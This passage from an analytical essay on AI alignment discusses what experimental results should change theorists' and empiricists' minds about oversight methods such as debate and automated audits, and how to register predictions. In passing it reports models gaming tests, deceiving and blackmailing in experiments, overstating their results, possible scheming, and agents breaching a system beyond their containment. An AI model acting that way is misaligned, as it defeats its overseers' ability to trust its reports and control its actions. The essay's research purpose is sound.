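People set the general directions, and the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. The comparison was with ordinary preprints, most of which would not get into *Science* or *Nature*. AI judges may also overrate the kind of care that AI authors take. This experiment therefore doesn't show that AIs frequently lead the kind of work Karnofsky had in mind.

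Mathematics is a better candidate. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #190*. If many of them turn out to be correct and interesting to mathematicians, that part of Karnofsky's condition may be close to being met, and he will find it harder to explain the lack of comparable alignment research.

He would have one good explanation, though. People, and sometimes computers, can check a proof, so a model gets plenty of reliable feedback when it learns mathematics. Much alignment research offers nothing similar, so models could fall behind in alignment because nobody can score their attempts, whether or not the work requires dangerous habits. Karnofsky didn't allow for this in 2023. It makes an absence of good alignment research more likely even if Soares is wrong, so that absence is weaker evidence for Soares.

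### Getting a clearer signal

It is unclear whether Karnofsky or Soares has said since 2023 how these results bear on their test. Soares's worry about the signal has since become more pressing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI-produced alignment research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. They expect this even from an AI that isn't trying to sabotage anything, because many of the tasks are vague and hard to supervise. An impressive paper might therefore persuade Karnofsky even if it contained such errors.

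Kirgis and colleagues' method would help with part of this. Researchers could give agents a question from an unpublished alignment paper and have the people who spent months on that question grade the answer. These graders would be more likely than a conference reviewer to notice a hidden error, though they might miss one they had made themselves.

Karnofsky and Soares could also check, before running the test, whether their tastes differ too much for it to work. Each would rate the human papers on Karnofsky's list and say which ones an AI could have written only with the habits Soares considers dangerous. If Soares put the 20th-percentile paper in that group, an AI that safely produced something comparable should change his mind considerably. If he thought a harmless AI could have written nearly everything on the list, they would need a harder example.

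## What would discourage empiricists

Soares and Karnofsky tried to agree on observations that would change a theorist's mind. Theorists can also ask what would change an empiricist's mind, because AI companies' plans assume that oversight methods will keep working, or that researchers will notice in time if they don't. Several empiricists have said what would worry them, but few have named an experiment and almost none have given a threshold.

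### Anthropic's pessimistic scenario

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) distinguishes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques such as RLHF are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

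Anthropic writes that in the pessimistic scenario, the failure of its safety techniques would be "a key indicator that AI safety is insoluble". It doesn't say which techniques would have to fail, on which models or how often. A failure would also fit the intermediate scenario, in which early attempts fail and later ones succeed. Anthropic is clearer about its response, which would be to publish the evidence and press the world's institutions to prevent the development of dangerous AI.

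Success with oversight would also be ambiguous. Anthropic expects that if its oversight work goes well, it will produce models that appear aligned even in very hard tests. It says this could mean that the world is in a very optimistic scenario or in one of the most pessimistic ones, where a model only pretends to be aligned. It considers the two nearly impossible to tell apart without interpretability.

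In a hypothetical example, someone gives the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. They think models have an 80% chance of passing the hard tests in either extreme scenario and a 30% chance in the intermediate one. If the models pass, the probabilities of the scenarios become 32%, 36% and 32%. Both extreme scenarios have become more likely, and the optimist and the pessimist have no more reason to agree than before.

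Anthropic also warns that signs of the pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot", and says it should assume it may be in that scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it isn't. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't help anyone recognize the signs. A forum reader complained that the company gave no probabilities for the scenarios, although its strategy of building ever larger models is much riskier in the pessimistic one.

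In a small play-money prediction market, *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, traders bet on which scenario Anthropic will announce before 2030. They gave 56% to the intermediate scenario, 11% to the optimistic one, 4% to the pessimistic one and 29% to no announcement. Even well-informed traders would be forecasting what the company will say, which may differ from what its researchers believe.

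### Leike's conditions

In December 2022, Leike defended OpenAI's plan to improve RLHF, use AI to help people evaluate AI, and then automate alignment research in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wrote that current models are "easy mode" and that people who can't win there shouldn't expect to win later, though they might win now and still fail later. So he agrees with Soares that a failure today would be more informative than a success, but he didn't say what would count as winning.

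Leike was more specific about whether people can evaluate research more easily than they can produce it. He said that if reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, agreed no more often than chance, people should count that as evidence against alignment research being easy to automate. In an experiment, two committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject a paper. Leike called this incredibly high, considering that reviewers spend about a hundredth as much time on a paper as its authors do.

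That condition specifies a measurement and a threshold, and the program met the threshold. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree on 62.5% of them, because both would reject most papers. The reviewers therefore achieved about 39% of the possible improvement over chance. Two committees can also agree because both missed the same flaw, and Leike acknowledged that evaluation may be much harder when an author is trying to fool the reviewers.

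His other main measurement is the discriminator-critique gap, which he explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a copy of an answer and train a model to tell the two versions apart. They then have the model write a critique and check whether the critique mentions the flaw. If the model identifies the flawed version 95% of the time, but its critiques are only good enough for 70% accuracy, the gap is 25 points, meaning the model detects flaws that its critiques leave out.

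Leike said a large gap "would be very worrying", but did not say how large. In 2022 he had reported that the gap was surprisingly small, and that his team had struggled to find a clean example of the problem even in tasks designed to produce one. He was also worried that the gap did not shrink in larger models, but he didn't treat this as a serious setback, because such a gap is acceptable in an automated researcher if people can find its flaws another way. To threaten his plan, a study would have to show that serious flaws get past every available check.

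Leike's interviewer raised the possibility that the discriminator might learn to recognize what people consider a problem instead of actual problems, in which case the gap could be small even though the overseers were wrong. Leike suggested having AI systems plant the flaws and having people verify why each altered version is worse. He also proposed training a model to be deceptive and measuring how much effort it takes to get that model past the overseers. This is a real test of an oversight method, but he didn't say how little effort would discourage him.

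An early result shows how easily an experimenter can blame the experiment's design instead of the oversight method. Leike's team asked people who couldn't program to find problems in code with AI assistance, and they didn't know what to ask. He concluded that overseers need some knowledge of the subject. This is reasonable, but that requirement limits what oversight can do, because people may someday know as little about an AI's work as those participants knew about code.

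### A year that worried an optimist

Leike has since moved to Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he says he became quite nervous in early 2025. Developers were using much more reinforcement learning, and several of the resulting models cheated on tests, deceived people or resorted to blackmail in experiments. He wrote an internal memo about it, which he says "didn't age well".

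He changed his mind mainly because of automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke bad behavior from another and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved considerably in these audits between May and November 2025, and simple additions to their training data brought some kinds of misbehavior close to zero. Bad results had discouraged him, and these better ones reassured him. But he considers the audits very imperfect, and they depend on current overseers being able to recognize bad behavior.

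Leike reports that his team's scalable oversight research concentrated on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear measure of success, for much of 2025 but made little progress on them. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has correct labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had nothing to improve.

In 2022, Leike said that oversight needed to scale only far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, which he now calls a hard fuzzy task. A failure of oversight on such tasks might have been discouraging, but he argues that much alignment research has measurable goals, such as a higher performance gap recovered (PGR), and that automating the engineering alone would help people enormously. Models could also make up for poor research taste by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

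A commenter on the essay objected that judgment isn't a separate part of research. A model that writes code for an experiment makes dozens of small decisions about what to plot and which patterns to mention, and copies of one model may all make the same mistakes. If so, repeating the experiment with the same model won't reveal them. Leike's new position could still fail, for example if human experts repeated a sample of AI-run studies and often reached different conclusions, though he hasn't said what rate of disagreement would be too high.

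### Hacked rewards and plateaus

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wants debate to provide "a reward signal that the AI cannot hack", an unusually strict goal that he gave in an informal explanation Stein-Perlman posted on a forum. Read literally, the goal would be missed if a model clearly won even one debate with a bad answer. Shah presumably doesn't mean it that literally, but he didn't say what rate of hacking would make him give up on debate.

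He also hopes debate will make a given model better at tasks without a known answer. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with debate and one with ordinary human ratings, and having experts compare their work. If the debate copy did no better over a range of tasks, one of the main practical reasons for using debate would disappear. A participant in the same discussion thought usefulness was the most important reason for this research, because people would probably notice milder effects of a bad reward before it caused a catastrophe.

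*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment is still improving even though models have become too capable for people to supervise reliably. It attributes this partly to models not scheming or colluding much, which lets them monitor one another. Empiricists would presumably be discouraged if alignment plateaued or collusion became widespread.

But empiricists disagree about whether anyone has reached the point where the plateau could occur. In November 2025, Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, and Leike said much the same two months later. If they are right, the absence of a plateau isn't yet evidence that oversight works beyond human ability. Researchers could test their claim by planting serious faults in records of models' work and giving expert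 reviewers plenty of time but no AI help. If the reviewers found nearly all the faults, oversight beyond human ability would still be untested.

### A list of "bad news"

The forum comment that sandwiching had "worked wonderfully" was a reply to Hubinger's essay. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes it and identifies its author as Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who previously worked at Redwood Research and FAR.AI. He quit his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

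After Hubinger answered him, Garriga-Alonso listed the beliefs his optimism most depended on and wrote that it would be "bad news" for his view if any were wrong. He didn't propose studies, so the table gives one way to test each belief.

| Belief | Possible study | Bad news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each model helps people align the next, with less and less effort | Record the human work needed to bring each new model to the same score in an expert audit | The work increases |
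| Values do not drift arbitrarily far apart | Let each model train the next, then compare all their judgments with the first model's | Disagreement keeps growing |
| Capability does not continually accelerate, though one or two larger jumps are possible | Have each new model hide flaws in its work and count how many the previous model finds | The share found keeps falling |
| Models that seem aligned do not produce false safety research without a visible trace | Repeat their experiments independently and look for signs of intent behind false results | A deliberate falsehood with no trace |

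Chen and colleagues tested one step of the kind in the first row, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing training data for Claude Opus 4.8. Their test didn't show whether people's share of the work is falling from one generation to the next. Garriga-Alonso accepted that Anthropic's continued reliance on human review should lower his confidence, but added that he had expected it. That reliance can lower his confidence only to the extent that he didn't expect it.

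Testing the second belief requires a chain of several models, because small changes may accumulate. If each model alters 2% of the judgments it inherits and no later model changes them back, the tenth successor will agree with the original on about 82% of them. If later models correct some of the changes, disagreement should level off. Researchers could already run such a chain with small models, but they would have to replace "arbitrarily far" with a limit, because no finite chain can show unlimited drift.

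The third belief led to a dispute about which units to measure capability in. Hubinger argued that capability grows exponentially, so each model exceeds its predecessor by a larger margin and is harder for that predecessor to oversee. He cited METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, and AI companies' revenue. Garriga-Alonso compared these measurements to sound pressure, which can rise exponentially while perceived loudness rises in equal steps.

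Another participant pointed out that models' scores in head-to-head comparisons, and on an index built from many benchmarks, had risen roughly linearly. Even METR's measurements are compatible with a constant gap between successive models. Suppose a model completes one-hour tasks half the time and its successor completes two-hour tasks half the time. If someone split a two-hour task into two one-hour parts, the older model could complete both about a quarter of the time. Hubinger replied that people can't always split tasks this way, and gave overseeing a smarter system as an example.

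The study in the table measures what matters for oversight more directly than the graphs do, and neither side can settle this by choosing a different graph. If successive models found 80%, 79% and 81% of their successors' hidden flaws, the gap that matters for oversight would be constant, even if the length of tasks they could complete kept doubling. If they found 80%, 65% and 45%, the result would count against Garriga-Alonso's belief. Another optimist, writing about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, stated the belief more starkly, saying he doesn't expect an alignment technique to work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour training run.

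The belief about false research is the easiest to refute, because one well-documented case would be enough. Hubinger doubts that a model would need to leave evidence, since it could spoil an experiment by reversing a sign without much visible reasoning. Another participant replied that careful cross-checking would force the model to reason more about how to avoid getting caught. Investigators could compare how much the model reasons with and without cross-checking. They would need to define "seeming aligned" in advance, because otherwise an optimist could say that any model caught falsifying results had never seemed aligned.

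Garriga-Alonso also predicted that developers can train models against detectors of their internal states without teaching the models to evade the detectors, though his view doesn't require this. Hubinger worries about such evasion. Garriga-Alonso said a study by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave had made him much less worried about it, so a laboratory result had changed his mind, but in a direction that supported his view.

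### How much the successes were worth

In another forum discussion, someone asked why experienced researchers were becoming more optimistic as RLHF continued to work, when its continued success had been predictable three years earlier because pessimists expected the failure to come later. One participant answered that models had behaved well in situations unlike their training more often than people might have expected in 2022, even as they went from about a hundred steps of reasoning to millions. The participant tentatively estimated the strength of this evidence at "~1 bit?".

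One bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds. For the claim that alignment would carry over well, it would raise a probability of 10% to 18%, or one of 50% to 67%.

The estimate also implies that the participant thought things had at least an even chance of going visibly wrong by now if the claim were false. If success is twice as likely when the claim is true, it can be at most 50% likely when the claim is false, since no probability exceeds 100%. The questioner seems to think failure was less likely than that. For someone who gave success a 90% chance even if the claim were false, the likelihood ratio can't be above 1.11, or about 0.15 bits.

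The questioner admitted to not having recorded such probabilities for particular levels of capability. Others in the discussion disputed how good the results had been, citing Sydney and an extremely flattering version of GPT-4o. Another complained that optimists kept citing Claude 3 Opus instead of newer models, which are better at recognizing when they are being tested.

Some people have changed their estimates much more. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. That is a shift of between 3 and 4 bits. One bit of good news would have lowered an estimate of 45% to 29%. His estimate covers more than whether oversight works, and he may have been responding to other evidence, such as how well he thinks models can monitor one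 another.

Hubinger's revision was more limited. In early 2024 he had put a 5–10% chance on catastrophe from scaling up models trained only to predict text, and he has since lowered that to 1–5%. He had put a 20–25% chance on catastrophe from models that learn to pursue their own long-term goals when developers train them to achieve results over long periods, for example by running a business. He thinks researchers have hardly encountered this yet, so he didn't count today's well-behaved models as strong evidence against it. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* criticizes casual optimists on similar grounds.

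Hubinger wants to study the problem by deliberately producing it in experimental models. It would be especially discouraging if researchers could reliably tell that a model is misaligned but couldn't correct it without also teaching it to evade their tests. Hubinger already considers this outcome plausible. He gave no threshold for it, but it is specific enough for an experiment to produce.

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, compared current models with his past expectations in a comment on his post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He focused on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers while appearing cooperative. He thinks that in 2024 he would have given about a 2% chance of scheming in a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That estimate is partly a reconstruction, but an unpublished draft from October 2024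 gives about 4% for considerably more capable models.

On those numbers, the apparent absence of scheming could have encouraged him only slightly. Seeing an outcome that someone considers 98% likely can raise their confidence in any claim from 50% to at most about 51%. Clear evidence of scheming would have been a major surprise.

Other results surprised him more. He wrongly expected companies not to release models that obviously cheat, because he thought they could easily train the cheating away. He also expected models that cheat so much to hide it more often and to deny it more when asked. Training has also had more predictable effects than he expected. He now thinks misalignment is technically easier to deal with at a given level of capability, but that companies will deal with it less competently.

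Greenblatt told Transformer that basic oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but he didn't say what he had expected. In his post, he finds that models exaggerate their results, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on difficult tasks that people can't easily check. This may be an early failure of oversight, because training that rewards whatever looks good to an overseer would produce this pattern.

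### Whether an incident counts against oversight

Leike's 2026 essay attributes most of the misbehavior of 2025 to faulty training. Anthropic reduced blackmail with new training data, and when Claude Opus 4.5 recognized too often that it was being tested, researchers found and removed a dataset that contributed to the problem. On this interpretation, each repair counts in the program's favor. The interpretation would be easier to judge if Anthropic said in advance what it would conclude from a repaired problem returning in a more capable model.

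The same question arises for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Containment failed, because the agents reached a system they weren't supposed to attack. Training may have failed too, if it rewarded agents for high scores regardless of how they got them. By Shah's standard, that would also be an oversight failure, since the agents would have learned to exploit a flawed reward.

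The incident would count most directly against an oversight method if a person or a monitoring model had followed the agents' activity and judged it acceptable. If neither was watching, the incident would show only that the company wasn't using the method. Investigators could distinguish these cases by giving the agents' records, up to shortly before the attack, to reviewers who don't know what happened next. If reviewers with AI assistance usually approved the agents' behavior, empiricists would have good reason to be discouraged.

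## Why few predictions have been registered, and what registering one takes

To register a prediction, a forecaster specifies the experiment, the outcome and what they will conclude, and publishes them before anyone knows the result. Forecasts of oversight experiments rarely include all these parts. Christiano and Uesato gave probabilities for the French experiment in 2021, but neither set a threshold for success. *Confirmation bias* includes preregistered predictions, but these concerned particular comparisons and didn't commit either camp to a conclusion about oversight. Karnofsky and Soares described observations that should change their minds, but didn't set a date or name a judge.

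Researchers probably make more forecasts than they publish. Greenblatt's 2024 estimate for scheming, for example, stayed in an unpublished draft until he cited it in 2026. A private forecast can help the forecaster learn, but outsiders who see it later can't tell how many other drafts contained worse guesses.

### Why there are so few

The best-documented reason few predictions have been registered is that people who disagree strongly about how AI will turn out often expect the same results along the way. In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for bets on AI progress. Christiano (2022) reports in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that they tried to find events Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

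Yudkowsky's comments on that post show what went wrong. He had named several outcomes that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including programmers earning $10 million a year and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, and he thought the alignment risk would come before anyone spent that much. A third was that the world economy would double within some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on that, but Yudkowsky could hardly win until just before the end of the world.

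Soares also writes, in *Hashing out long-standing disagreements seems low-value*, that established thinkers "already agree about most things that can be cheaply tested". This explains why they rarely bet against each other, but not why they publish so few forecasts. Someone who expects an oversight method to succeed on current models can still say so before the experiment, and say how likely that success would be if the method were going to fail later.

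Soares also thinks trying to resolve old disagreements is a poor use of his time. He estimates, very roughly, that he spent 100 hours trying to reach agreement with Christiano and another 105 with four people who then worked at Open Philanthropy, including 20 with Karnofsky. He tried ordinary argument, discussions with a facilitator, slow written exchanges and live written debates, and none of them seemed to speed things up. In 2014 he hoped people would agree if they stayed in a room long enough, but he now thinks even weeks together wouldn't be enough.

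This is one theorist's documented reason for not looking for cruxes with his opponents, but it is a weaker reason not to register predictions. A forecast takes much less time than 100 hours of argument, and the two sides only have to agree on how to read the result. Soares himself recommends that people write down what they believe, partly so that others can notice when observations support or undermine it. He thinks arguments mostly persuade bystanders, and a record of forecasts could do the same. One commenter on his post wrote that machine learning engineers have little reason to engage with a field whose theories rarely make predictions that differ from ordinary expectations.

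The camps also disagree about which claim a result would bear on. In November 2021 Shah sent Yudkowsky a draft summary of Yudkowsky's debate with Richard Ngo. The summary called one line of reasoning Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky asked people to stop labeling his arguments this way, since he had chosen his answers to suit Ngo's questions. In their published discussion, Shah then asked Yudkowsky whether this was the argument that mattered most or one of several independent arguments, in which case refuting it would make almost no difference. Anyone designing an experiment to test the argument would need to know the answer to judge how much a result should change the conclusion.

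People in the same camp can also disagree about what would change their minds. One commenter on Soares's post said MIRI would throw a party and close if someone produced a good enough critique of the claim that AGI won't have human-friendly values by default. Another commenter doubted this, because weaker AIs might still kill everyone before a friendly superhuman one could stop them.

Yudkowsky's further objection concerns the kind of theory he holds. Ngo had asked him for impressive advance predictions from his account of consequentialism, roughly the idea that an AI able to make high-impact plans must forecast outcomes and find ways around obstacles. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was treating the idea like Newton's theory of gravity, which led to the discovery of Neptune, when it was more like probability theory or calculus. He thought the right question was how people know that real AI systems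 will approximate the abstraction.

Ngo answered that he couldn't tell whether the abstraction was well defined, because it was in Yudkowsky's head, not his. He wanted predictions for the same reason people ask each other to bet, to separate real forecasts from explanations made up afterwards. Ngo has the better case on oversight, because the claim that future AI systems will fit a certain abstraction is about the world, unlike calculus, which no experiment can refute. Someone who believes the claim can say what they expect to see first.

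Theorists may have registered few predictions because they don't expect any particular result. In the first conversation of their series, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether his model ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that "there is very very little which my model of intelligence rules out", and said an AI might prove a hard theorem by memorizing a vast number of shallow patterns. Someone whose model rules out so little can still give probabilities, but those probabilities will often be close to other people's.

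Theorists have also complained that nobody asked for their predictions. In one forum exchange, a MIRI researcher, apparently Soares, wrote that MIRI had always expected GPT-3 to give acceptable answers to simple ethical word problems. He wanted people to ask MIRI's researchers what they predicted before citing such answers as evidence against them. His critic, apparently Christiano, partly agreed but thought Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about how well AI could usefully and safely imitate people before it became dangerous. The critic also complained that nothing seemed to contradict the MIRI view "until the end of days".

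The MIRI researcher then said he would be surprised if programming assistants such as Copilot improved smoothly until they could build something as complex as Twitter on their own. He also doubted that an AI could fix subtle bugs in a large program before it was close to doing the core work of programming. He gave no probabilities or dates. He conceded that his critic predicted each small step of progress more narrowly and so scored a few points better every day, but he didn't think the difference was large. So theorists do make predictions when asked, but someone has to keep asking until the predictions are precise.

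Other explanations are mostly guesswork. One plausible but undocumented explanation is that researchers hold back forecasts because their designs change during the work. In 2019, OpenAI's debate team kept rewriting its rules to stop new kinds of evasion, so a forecast about the first version would have been of little use for the last. Machine learning may also lack the habit of preregistration, since researchers can often run a revised experiment the same day.

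There is better evidence that a forecaster gains little. Christiano calculated that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit for winning their bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, and that he himself would earn about an eighth of a bit if the AI fell short. He called such updates "slow going" and would have preferred many bets. Traders on a related play-money market complained about tying up their stakes for years. Fear for one's reputation is harder to document. A reader of Soares's post suggested private breaks of several days, so that people could change their minds without losing face, and insurance under which the winner of a debate would pay the loser. That reader evidently thought embarrassment was a serious obstacle, but Soares doesn't mention it.

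### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives high school students six problems over two days. In November 2021 Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at an Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. They took the basic conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI systems, but dropped its rule that developers must publish their code. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the time limits.

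When Christiano wrote up the bet in February 2022, he also said how he would respond to a gold medal. The last column of the table follows from his figures by conservation of expected evidence, but it wasn't in his post.

| Claim | Before | After a gold medal | Implied if there was none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI transforms the world by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 24% |
| AI progress becomes very sudden ("hard takeoff") | 30% | 50% | 28% |

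He called these numbers rough, but they are more specific than almost anything people have said about oversight experiments. He also said the bet would reveal little about deep facts of intelligence, because he had no trend in AI theorem proving to extrapolate and he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods.

Even so, people disagreed about how much the result should count. Christiano first wrote that if the two men started with equal weight as forecasters, Yudkowsky should get twice Christiano's weight after winning. A commenter thought a ratio of about 1.05 would be more reasonable, because neither man had studied the question much. Christiano moved his calculation to a footnote and agreed that it might be reasonable to update very little.

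The bet also needed many more rules than its short statement suggests. On *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about it, Christiano later explained how he would judge the 2025 contest:

- The AI gets 4.5 hours for each day's three problems, and only fully correct solutions count.
- He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.
- A company may not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.
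- It may not adjust its system after seeing the problems. He would give it the benefit of the doubt for attempts within a week of the contest, but become more suspicious after that.
- If the grading remained seriously uncertain, he would give his own probability that the answers deserved a gold medal.

One ambiguity still remained. Yudkowsky had at one point worded his forecast as a more than 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, which might include an AI built after the Olympiad in July. Christiano said he would have given that version about 10%. Traders also argued about whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems, until Christiano told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

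In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal level at the IMO. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google had officially entered, and the IMO certified its result. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its solutions. Each system solved the first five problems and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold. A reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* later reported that the market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed it. Neither system solved the sixth problem, so this result didn't count against Christiano's separate 4% forecast for the hardest problem.

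The forecasts showed who had been closer, but they didn't settle much else. Neither man seems to have published a full account of what he concluded. The reader who reported the result had lost track of which views about AI had produced the disagreement. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the medals showed little new progress, because systems had already performed at about that level on similar contests. By the time the medal came, Christiano had more than three years of other evidence to consider, so his probability for 2040 needn't have risen to exactly 40%.

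Christiano did learn something about his own forecasting. Before looking at any problems, he had thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate a lot within a week, but later suspected that a wish to stay consistent had kept the final figure too low. He also noted that Yudkowsky had picked the question on which they disagreed most, so Christiano was likely to have made a mistake on it. He judged that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

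Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, reported a larger miss. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes him as saying that in 2021 his doctoral adviser had him forecast AI's mathematical ability in July 2025. Wei predicted 30% on a benchmark of contest problems and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Because he had written down a number, he could later measure how far off he was.

The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a team could do much better at the Olympiad if its leader gave it several days, rewrote the problems, allowed the internet, submitted only the best of six answers, or quietly withdrew after a bad attempt. He therefore declined to comment on any company's self-reported result unless it had disclosed its method before the contest. Oversight researchers have at least as much freedom, because they can choose how long a debate lasts, which questions it covers,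 how the judges prepare and whether to report an unsuccessful run.

### The collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute took a different approach in April and May 2023. Its tournament on existential risks the year before had found that experts and skilled general forecasters disagreed widely about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues followed up with an adversarial collaboration between worried and skeptical participants. The participants forecast the answers to many questions and said how each answer would change their estimate of the risk, rather than having to find one bet that suited both sides.

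Dylan Matthews, who wrote about the study for Vox, observes that exposure to new information and opposing opinions didn't change participants' beliefs dramatically. The study's title also became less hopeful. The 2024 report was about the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, while *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is about its "limits".

This is consistent with Soares's experience, but the collaboration also produced something he wasn't trying to produce, a record of conditional forecasts that people can check as the answers arrive. Even the best question would close only about a twentieth of the gap between a typical pair, so a single answer won't persuade anyone. But several worried participants could find that events keep turning out as the skeptics expected, or the reverse.

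From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three highly skilled general forecasters what would change their estimates, then turned the answers into forecasting questions. These questions were more informative than AI questions from existing forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). This is initial evidence that theorists have more testable expectations than they publish, and that a patient interviewer can find them.

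Even careful wording can leave a question ambiguous. One reader of the 2024 report couldn't tell how difficult a task its question about self-replicating AI described. A model might only have to start new copies when someone switched one off, or it might have to break into secured computer clusters, which the reader thought would take a team of engineers.

The bet and the collaboration both relied on an outside organization to set the questions, and oversight research mostly lacks one. The Olympiad's organizers choose and grade the problems on a fixed date, independently of Christiano and Yudkowsky. In the collaboration, an institute wrote the questions and collected the answers. The people who run a debate study usually choose the questions, the judges and the baseline themselves, so a theorist can forecast the result only if they publish the design before running the study.

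### A registration written out

In the following example registration, the study and all the numbers are invented. The study would test debate on questions that need long arguments, because Barnes and Christiano found that liars could win on such questions.

- The claim is that people judging debates will be at least 85% accurate on such questions when the debaters are two model generations more capable than those in this study.
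- Two copies of one named model hold 400 debates, each on a different question in physics, mathematics or computer science. Experts have settled every answer, but a full justification would take at least 20 pages. The dishonest copy has trained to win by any means, including arguments with flaws that are hard to locate. The judges have degrees in other sciences, spend up to an hour on each debate and don't see the right answers until the study ends.
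- Two checks show whether the test is hard enough. Judges who see no debate must be right less than 65% of the time. When the model argues alone for a wrong answer, it must convince judges at least 40% of the time.
- Accuracy of 85% or more is a success, and accuracy below 75% is a failure. Anything in between is a middling result.
- The researchers may revise the design while using 40 practice questions. If they change it later, both forecasters restate their probabilities before anyone sees a result.
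- If either check fails, the test is void, and both forecasters keep their original credences. If experts come to doubt some of the answers and the outcome depends on those questions, it counts as middling.
- Each side names one referee, and those two choose a third. They rule on objections from transcripts, without knowing the judges' accuracy.

The gap between 75% and 85% reduces the risk that forecasters are judged right or wrong by chance. If the judges' true accuracy were 80%, a study with 400 independent debates would wrongly report a success or a failure about 1% of the time, compared with about 20% for a study with 100.

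Choosing the referees in advance takes little effort, and people already do it for ordinary bets. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the two sides named an adjudicator in case they disagreed about the outcome. One of them also asked how to turn winning such bets "into people actually updating". The next part of the registration is meant to help with this. In it, an optimist and a pessimist about debate each state how likely an outcome is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false.

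| | Optimist | Pessimist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credence in the claim beforehand | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of success, if true / false | 70% / 30% | 60% / 20% |
| Chance of a middling result, if true / false | 20% / 30% | 25% / 30% |
| Chance of failure, if true / false | 10% / 40% | 15% / 50% |
| Credence after success | 84% | 43% |
| Credence after a middling result | 61% | 17% |
| Credence after failure | 37% | 7% |

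The last three rows follow from the others by Bayes' rule. For the pessimist, a success gives

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 = 43%

A success would raise the pessimist's credence by 23 points, and a failure would lower the optimist's by 33. The gap between them, initially 50 points, would narrow to about 42 after a success or 30 after a failure. Readers could check whether each had moved as promised.

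The table can also be used to score the forecasts themselves. Overall, the optimist gives success a 58% chance and the pessimist gives it 28%. Success is about twice as likely on the optimist's forecast, so it would earn the optimist roughly one bit of credit, the same amount that Yudkowsky stood to gain from the Olympiad. A failure would earn the pessimist slightly more, because the pessimist gives it a 43% chance and the optimist gives it 19%.

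The pessimist's 20% chance of success if the claim is false already allows for the possibility that debate succeeds in the study because current models haven't discovered the best dishonest arguments, then fails later when models find them. The pessimist therefore shouldn't raise this possibility after a success as a new reason to keep their credence in the claim at 20%. If they consider the problem more serious, they should say so before the experiment. With a 50% chance of success if the claim is false, a success would raise their credence only from 20% to 23%, and everyone would know in advance that the study wasn't going to persuade them.

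### When both sides expect the same result

Suppose the researchers replace the long-argument questions with questions about a story, where a single quotation is often enough to establish the answer. The optimist now gives debate a 95% chance of success if the claim is true and 90% if it is false. The pessimist gives 92% and 90%. Both therefore think success is more than 90% likely, and debate does succeed. The optimist's confidence in the claim rises from 70% to 71%, and the pessimist's stays at about 20%. The optimist also earns almost no credit for the forecast, because the pessimist made nearly the same one.

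A failure would surprise both, but it wouldn't help much more. The optimist's estimate would fall to 54% and the pessimist's to 17%. Both would suspect a fault in this study, since they had expected debate to pass such an easy test whether or not it works in the long run.

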